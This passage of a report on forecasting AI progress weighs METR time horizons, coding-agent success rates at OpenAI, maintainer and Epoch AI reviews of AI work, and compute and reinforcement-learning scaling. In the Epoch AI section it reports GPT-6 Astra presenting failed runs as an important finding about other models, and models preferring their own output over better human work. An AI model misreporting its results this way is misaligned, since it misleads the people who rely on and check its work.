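where U is the multiple by which a researcher's output grew, M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The formula assumes that people use more code when it becomes cheap but that each addition is worth less than the last. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83.

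Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other work from 0.5 to 3, which gave values of U between 2.75 and 3.07. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, U fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa settled on about 2.5. The result depends more on the share of time spent coding, which Kwa held at one half throughout while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. At 30%, the same formula gives a U of 1.87.

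The larger question is whether eight times as many lines contain eight times as much useful code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool Kwa mentions at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

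Demirer and colleagues' results are a reason to give lines of code much less weight as a measure of productivity. In their data, interactive agents raised lines of code 8.4-fold, almost the same increase as at Anthropic, but pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. Kwa anticipates part of this objection. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't write much wordier code, so wordiness can explain little of the later growth. This argument doesn't account for code of little use, which would increase as code became easier to produce.

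By Kwa's formula, the 3.2-fold growth in code between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 corresponds to a 1.8-fold rise in output per researcher. Even a much smaller rise would be hard to call a plateau. Kwa also calculates that, if computing power for experiments stayed the same, a 2.83-fold rise in researchers' output would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times faster.

### What a plateau would imply about capability

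A firm's output may stop growing because models have stopped improving, or because better models are speeding up a shrinking part of the work. Output alone can't distinguish the two, but if models had stalled, coding, which comes before review, should have levelled off as well. Instead, Claude Code users committed more after Opus 4.5 came out, and the work that Codex engineers merged in a day grew through the first half of 2026. METR's pilot, in which people with a newer model reached the same result 1.8 times as fast, also suggests that models were still improving. This evidence and the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found make a bottleneck the better explanation of most reported plateaus.

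Reviewing AI-written code is a bottleneck partly because models can't yet reliably avoid errors and produce what the customer wanted. A model that did both would need much less review. METR's self-contained tasks leave out most of this review, so output could level off even while time horizons double every few months.

A plateau is also a poor guide to future output. In the example where coding is 30% of the work and becomes ten times faster, it then takes up only 4% of the job's new, shorter total time. Further progress in coding would hardly matter, but a tool that doubled the speed of everything else would take the whole job from 1.37 to 2.63 times its original speed. Output could then rise quickly after a long flat period, without any sudden improvement in the models' coding.

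At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The rates at which developers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat. Those are crude measures of quality, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear. If those rates stay flat as human review declines further, review, one of the main limits on output, will have begun to ease.

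## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A benchmark's scoring program checks whether code passes its tests. An employer also needs the code to fit the rest of the project, and needs someone to choose a problem worth solving. Benchmark charts could therefore be accurate about test results but misleading about real work. People who hold this view claim that agents do worse at real work than benchmarks suggest, and also that they are improving at it more slowly. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the evidence for the second is much weaker and varies with the success rate used.

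### What agents complete for OpenAI's researchers

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers assignments that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each assignment succeeded. OpenAI grouped the assignments by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful assignments in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

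In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) looked at how often agents succeeded without intervention. The figures in the table are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

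Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose new ones every day. OpenAI warns that the researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone. It could overstate or understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes some of that effect, but tasks of the same length can still become less routine, in which case the success rate would understate how much the agents had improved.

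The success rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. If a researcher delegates only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring goes from 10% to 30% of the assignments, the success rates above give an average that rises from 30% to 41%, even if the agents are no better at either job. Researchers may also have learned which assignments to keep for themselves.

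Higher spending may also explain part of the higher success rate, if some of the money bought more computation per task. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says such increases could have several causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes to scaffolds.

An unaided success rate of 46% can understate how useful agents are. A researcher who corrects an agent once and then gets a good result has still saved time, and may have stepped in only after changing their mind. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents.

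### Naam's ratios

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Two months earlier, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he had been sceptical that AI would soon rapidly improve itself. He attributes the gap to a selection effect. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to choose clear-cut problems over the messier ones found in ordinary work, even within computer science.

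Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length they complete at the same rate inside companies. For benchmarks, he converts a model's ECI score into the time horizon METR would be expected to find, which gives a figure even for models too strong for METR's tasks. For real work, he uses OpenAI's data and figures that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He makes the same comparison for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

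| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, matched to the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. That seems very short for agents that complete nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours, but METR's own formula gives a similar answer. It implies odds of success of (h/t)^β on a task of length t, where h is the 50% horizon. Taking 2.83 and 5.66 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two groups (on a logarithmic scale), the October figures give

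0.46/0.54 = (h/2.83)^β and 0.35/0.65 = (h/5.66)^β

Dividing one equation by the other gives 2^β = 1.58, so β is 0.66 and h is 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β), or about 16 minutes.

The 80% horizon is short because the curve is shallow. Success drops only from 46% to 35% when tasks double in length, so tasks have to be much shorter before it reaches 80%. Small errors in these rates therefore change the estimate a lot. If the 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, 10 minutes. Success rates on shorter tasks would make the estimate more precise.

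The gap is smaller at 50%, but still large. An internal horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for the best public models in November. This comparison is rough because the models and kinds of task differ. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection.

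### The index, Anthropic and impossible tasks

Naam added a response to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible.

The choice of index matters little, although a general index could overrate a model whose strengths lie outside programming. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. At recent rates, METR's horizon doubles with about every four points gained on the ECI. For a model with Astra's profile, using the software score, which is two points below the overall score, would lower the expected horizon by less than a third and reduce the ratio from 33 to about 24.

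Converting ECI scores into hours causes more trouble. The conversion puts the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September at an 80% success rate. METR's direct measurements reached about the same length in November, but at a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would make METR's equivalent figure roughly 5 to 7 hours, or about 23 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's measurements therefore support a ratio close to the matched ratio of 33, and much of the 133 ratio comes from extrapolation.

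A lead at Anthropic seems unlikely to explain the missing progress. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace, and no public measure shows Anthropic that far ahead. In the matched comparison, the benchmark score and the internal data are also for the same company's model, so another company's lead is irrelevant. Anthropic does appear to have made fast progress recently. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but the sceptics already accept that models succeed on such tasks.

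Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete over how much they disclose. Until Anthropic publishes comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents do much better at real work than OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that lies in someone else's system. If more than a fifth of assignments were like this, no agent could succeed on 80% of them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, the success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 33. If 25% were impossible, the horizon would be almost an hour. Impossible tasks could explain the whole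 gap only if they made up about half of the assignments, which is hard to believe of work that people chose to delegate.

Much of Naam's gap could come from a difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time, which may matter more than any of these objections. METR times people who are new to a project, and in a comparison by Kwa and colleagues, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a job that METR would count as ten hours could count as one or two at OpenAI. Correcting for that would cut the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

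This would still leave the benchmark figure a poor guide to the time saved at work. When a company delegates a task to AI, it saves the time its own employee would have spent. An employer who sees "seven hours" on a chart and expects to save seven hours of an experienced engineer's time will be disappointed, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Work that people have to judge

Other tests avoid the problem of units by having people judge the result. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four people who maintain software projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these fixes had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The reviewers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know which fixes were written by AI.

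The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so METR counted 68% as a full score. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when software did. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program.

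METR does not interpret this as a fixed limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and submit a revision, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the one-half figure is probably out of date for the best models of late 2026. The study still shows that a hidden test can miss much of what a maintainer cares about, even in a change of a few lines.

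Judgment was also the weak point in METR's November tests. Besides longer tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues included work that resembles the less routine parts of AI research. They asked models to design evaluations that METR might use, and METR's researchers scored the proposals and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, such work is harder to train for than mathematics or code because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

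Models are nonetheless improving at such work. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no proposal was useful, unless the bar is lower than METR's needs. Verbal ratings also cannot provide a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks without checkable answers will remain difficult to establish.

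Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Employees wrote rubrics listing what they would require of a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

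One failure shows why a person would still have had to check everything. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed this work. Models generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

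In the next round, three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on the ECI. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in how well they do a particular organisation's work. The result gives some support to the idea that Anthropic is ahead on real tasks, but by much less than 18 months. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about any success rate from an AI classifier, including OpenAI's.

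All these tests start with a task that someone has already defined. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that this leaves out an important part of most jobs. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep doing the essential work in between, which is hard to put into words. In his view, even an agent that succeeded at every delegated task would not automate the whole process. He points to software companies that still need their engineers and ship only moderately faster, even though AI now writes nearly all their code. He is also making a prediction about future models, which a model that became good at choosing tasks would undermine. METR's results on evaluation design suggest that models were at best starting to do so in November 2026.

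### Whether the gap is widening

Showing that real-world performance is growing more slowly requires measurements from two dates, and most of this evidence has only one. Naam bases the claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which he finds grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. As a rough check, the table applies the same formula as before to OpenAI's published rates for March and October. It also shows the results if 15% of the tasks were impossible in both months.

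| Assumption about the tasks | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| All possible | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% impossible | 50% | 65 minutes | 3.5 hours | 4 months |
| 15% impossible | 80% | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 7 months |

At an 80% success rate, Naam appears to be right. The internal horizon hardly grew in seven months, while at METR's latest pace of doubling every 3.6 months it would have almost quadrupled. At a 50% success rate, it grew 2.6-fold, which is slower than that pace but faster than METR's earlier trend of doubling every seven months. If a modest share of the tasks are impossible, growth at 50% is close to METR's latest pace.

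The rows for 50% deserve more weight because the 50% horizon in October fell within OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group, which keeps the estimate near the data, whereas the 80% horizon was far below both groups. The 80% horizon also barely moved because agents improved most on the longer tasks, where their odds of success rose 3.6-fold, compared with 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. That flattened the curve and pulled the 80% horizon down, even though agents did better in both groups. Growth at high reliability may still be slow, which would matter to anyone who wants to stop checking an agent's work. But these four percentages can't establish that, particularly since researchers may have changed what they delegate.

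The maintainer study is the only other test here that compares trends directly. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the automated tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is significant only by a lenient threshold. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. It also disappeared at one of the three projects. METR calls this weak evidence. Maintainers could also see some progress that the tests missed, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

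Epoch AI's staff tests are too recent to show a trend. The best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, but the two rounds were three weeks apart and used different sets of models, so they are weak evidence of the pace of progress. Epoch AI has also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but holds down the average, so a flat score over the coming years would not necessarily mean that AI had stopped taking over work.

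A model's rubric score can also rise for a long time before an employer can hand it the job. Suppose an employer accepts work only if it meets all ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, about 1% of its work is acceptable. At 82% the share is 14%, at 95% it is 60%, and at 98% it is 82%. An employer who counted only work that was usable without changes would see almost none during the early gains, then a rapid rise, even if the model had improved at a steady pace.

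## Whether computing power and training methods can keep driving growth

A curve fitted to past results doesn't show why growth would continue or stop, so forecasters also look at what AI companies put into developing their systems. The largest input is computing power, or compute, which the companies have bought in rapidly growing amounts. If they can't keep doing so, growth in capability should eventually slow, unless better methods or research done by AI compensate.

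### From money to capability

A company buys or rents chips, and the number of chips, their speed and the time they run determine how many calculations go into training a model. More calculations allow a larger model, more data or more practice. Better algorithms and cleaner data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers combine the two as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

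Most of the growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The efficiency figure is Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Epoch AI published in February.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
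| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Training efficiency | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from higher spending and one-quarter from better chips. The recent trend is uncertain because companies now disclose little about their largest training runs.

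Efficiency is harder still to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that it improves about three- or fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold by tracking the least compute any model has used to reach a given score. Ho thinks better data explain much of the gain. Some of it may also depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest came from algorithms that help more as training runs grow. Ho gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30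 times larger. If gains of this kind are common, efficiency will improve more slowly when growth in compute slows.

Steady doubling of the time horizon has needed exponentially growing inputs because each doubling takes several times as much compute as the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that the horizon rises with effective compute to the power 0.454. Doubling it therefore takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, and doubling it ten times takes about four million times as much.

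On that estimate, ordinary growth in compute can't explain the recent pace. For the horizon to grow tenfold a year, effective compute has to grow about 160-fold. Training compute grows fivefold, so efficiency would have to improve 32-fold. That is within Ho's interval but nine times the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from METR's earlier data. Something else must have helped since 2024, and the leading candidate is reinforcement learning.

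### The boost from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, Josh You argued that reinforcement learning was growing too fast to sustain its pace. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much reasoning training as o1, released four months earlier. Companies could afford such jumps because they were spending little on this stage. Josh You cited Ege Erdil's estimate that reinforcement learning for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about $1 million of compute, about a fifth of the cost of pre-training.

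The table shows what happens if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold every four months until it reaches half of the total. In this scenario, total training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate You used.

| Months | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share of total | Growth in the latest four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
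| 4 | 159 | 10 | 6% | 10 times |
| 8 | 252 | 100 | 40% | 10 times |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 2 times |
| 16 | 635 | 317 | 50% | 1.6 times |

OpenAI's published charts suggest that each tenfold increase in reasoning training adds roughly the same number of points on a mathematics test. If so, a 1.6-fold increase adds only a fifth as much as a tenfold one. Josh You therefore expected growth in reasoning training to fall to the overall rate within about a year, and thought progress might slow too.

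Longer tasks make the problem worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model may have to write about a million tokens on a one- or two-hour task before the training process can determine whether it succeeded. Each reward then takes far more compute than a reward for a short answer, and the amount rises as companies train on longer tasks.

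Ord argued in *How well does RL scale* that reinforcement learning contributed less than it seems. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, and much of their improvement came from having the models write about 30 times as much before answering. A company pays for that extra writing every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about 16 months.

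Based on this argument, *metr time horizons now 10x year* forecast in early 2026 that growth would slow, with horizons again doubling only every seven months in 2027. The boost would still have been valuable, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have. Commenters on the post thought growth in METR's 80% horizons was already slowing, as it seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3, though from a higher level.

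By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the main measures. METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months, and the best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. One forecaster had also expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that it would probably be faster, partly because AI had become more useful in AI research.

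The forecast may be right about the mechanism but wrong about the date. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. The nearest public figure is for Cursor, a smaller developer. It used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post. If the leading companies have also reached that point, more efficient training or AI's help with research must be sustaining the pace. If they haven't, some of the easy growth from scaling up reinforcement learning is still to come.

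### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how far time horizons would fall behind if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, A is efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve efficiency. λ sets how much adding experimental compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

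Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate settles down only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, the result is

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

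with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. The constant c was close to 1 for OpenAI between 2018 and 2025, when its research compute and its models' horizons rose at nearly the same pace. Halving the growth rate of compute would then stretch a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months.

The result requires F to be a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose larger versions use more compute than the smaller ones but nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and most of the models' horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

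Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in 2025, which show growth slowing from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings happen at the slower pace. If doublings start to take 14 months instead of seven, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. When they also allowed for the levelling-off among larger models, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

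The model's dates are already too late, because horizons have grown much faster than its starting trend. At METR's latest pace, the best models would reach one-month tasks in about September 2027, before the assumed slowdown begins. The faster growth also makes it doubtful that c is constant. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which puts c nearer 1.7. The central argument could still hold, because even with this higher value, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would reduce horizon growth from tenfold to about threefold, roughly the pace before 2024.

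### Money, chips and power

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's supply triples each year, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

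Money limits how fast total computing power can grow. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half the present size of the US economy. That would be affordable only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

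Finance looks less restrictive in the short run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Google and the chip designer Broadcom, which both profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped. Drawing on a discussion with executives at specialist cloud companies, The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck. Both views could be right, because a company without a guarantor as strong as Google would find it harder to borrow on such terms.

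Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The main difficulty with electricity is the time needed to build sites that can supply and use it. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so a company can't quickly make up for a site it failed to start.

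Training also competes with serving customers for chips, and a company without enough for both has to choose between its current users and its next model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the world's capacity to generate AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described usage limits and outages for Anthropic's paying customers in April.

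Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than nine months make little economic sense. It also estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020, a pace that would bring them to that limit around 2027. If run length then stayed fixed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless companies added chips faster.

AI could keep improving even if spending stayed constant. Companies would still add chips every year, the new chips would be better, and researchers could keep improving their methods. But the exponential growth in compute that has accompanied the exponential growth in horizons would end.

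### Whether AI labour can replace compute

AI could offset slower growth in compute by doing more of the research. In a July 2026 note published by METR, Kwa guessed that research as a whole would go twice as fast once AI made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. The formula Tadepalli used, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives almost exactly the same result.

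The same formula gives the amount of labour needed to replace the missing compute. If experimental compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, after three years a company has an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and it needs 5.5 times as much research labour to keep software progress at the same speed. That increase would be very hard to achieve by hiring but looks possible with AI agents. However, the final training runs would also be an eighth of their expected size, and researchers would have to find an extra eightfold gain in efficiency to make up for that.

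Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, so they assume that more of it can't make up for slower compute growth. When they add labour, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume labour grows as fast as OpenAI's human staff, about 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a company whose agents do most of the research.

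The main objection is that experiments need chips. If the most valuable improvements show up only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a million virtual researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon have more ideas than they could test. The agents run on chips too, so companies have to divide their supply between running agents and running experiments. In a July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell writes that progress may also depend on how well companies can divide research among many agents and recombine the results.

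On the other hand, better researchers waste fewer experiments, and AI may learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Ho finds the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky. Nobody has observed research in which labour grows a hundredfold while compute hardly grows, so the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 may also fail in that case.

### Where a slowdown would show first

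Large computing sites take about two years to build, so construction plans give the earliest warning of a slowdown. Epoch AI reported in June that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI did not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Meta's Hyperion is due to more than double the record by January 2028. Delays at Hyperion and similar sites would slow the growth of the models that companies planned to train there.

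Chip sales are an early indicator of growth in computing power, since buyers usually need three to six months to put new chips to work. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slipped below 2.5-fold a year, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Several more quarters of slow growth after those chips arrive would be stronger evidence of a slowdown.

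The AI companies' budgets are a more direct sign. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its internal forecast for the end of 2027 implies slower growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Lenders might react sooner than the companies do. In Anthropic's chip financing, investors charged 8.5% on the debt that Broadcom did not guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. A widening gap would suggest growing doubt that the revenue will arrive.

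A company could hide a chip shortage for a while by moving chips from serving customers to training. Users would then see tighter usage limits or higher prices before the models stopped improving. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year, though rapidly growing demand can explain that without any slowdown in supply.

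## How the forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made many predictions for specific dates since early 2025, and some can now be checked. On coding ability, forecasts that growth would level off have been the least accurate so far, including the Wharton team's prediction of a four-hour ceiling. Forecasts that extended METR's long-run trend came closer but underestimated the pace of growth.

### METR's month-long tasks

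In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. They extended the seven-month doubling time, which gave dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also had evidence that those dates might be too late, because OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, the best models would have reached about 12 hours in November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours, on harder tasks, which puts progress about eight months ahead of the trend.

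That result is weak evidence about ordinary jobs, where Naam and others find much shorter horizons. Kwa and colleagues tried to check for this problem by scoring their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR could therefore record a one-month horizon in 2027 while agents still failed at much of what an employee does in a month.

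### The *AI 2027* scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how coding agents might speed up AI research until it produced superintelligence. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each later year 5% would also call 2027 the most likely year, but would not reach even odds until the end of 2031.

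The scenario's details are a poor test of the forecast, and comparing its pace with events is a fairer one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained that they chose what seemed most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in specifics they thought improbable. Lifland gave the particular goals of their fictional AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

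Early checks showed AI progress well behind the scenario's forecasts. In August 2025, tdko noted that the scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, while the best real score was about 75%. The accompanying graph also had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and tdko correctly doubted that any model would reach four hours in time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32 minutes in November, about an eighth of the forecast.

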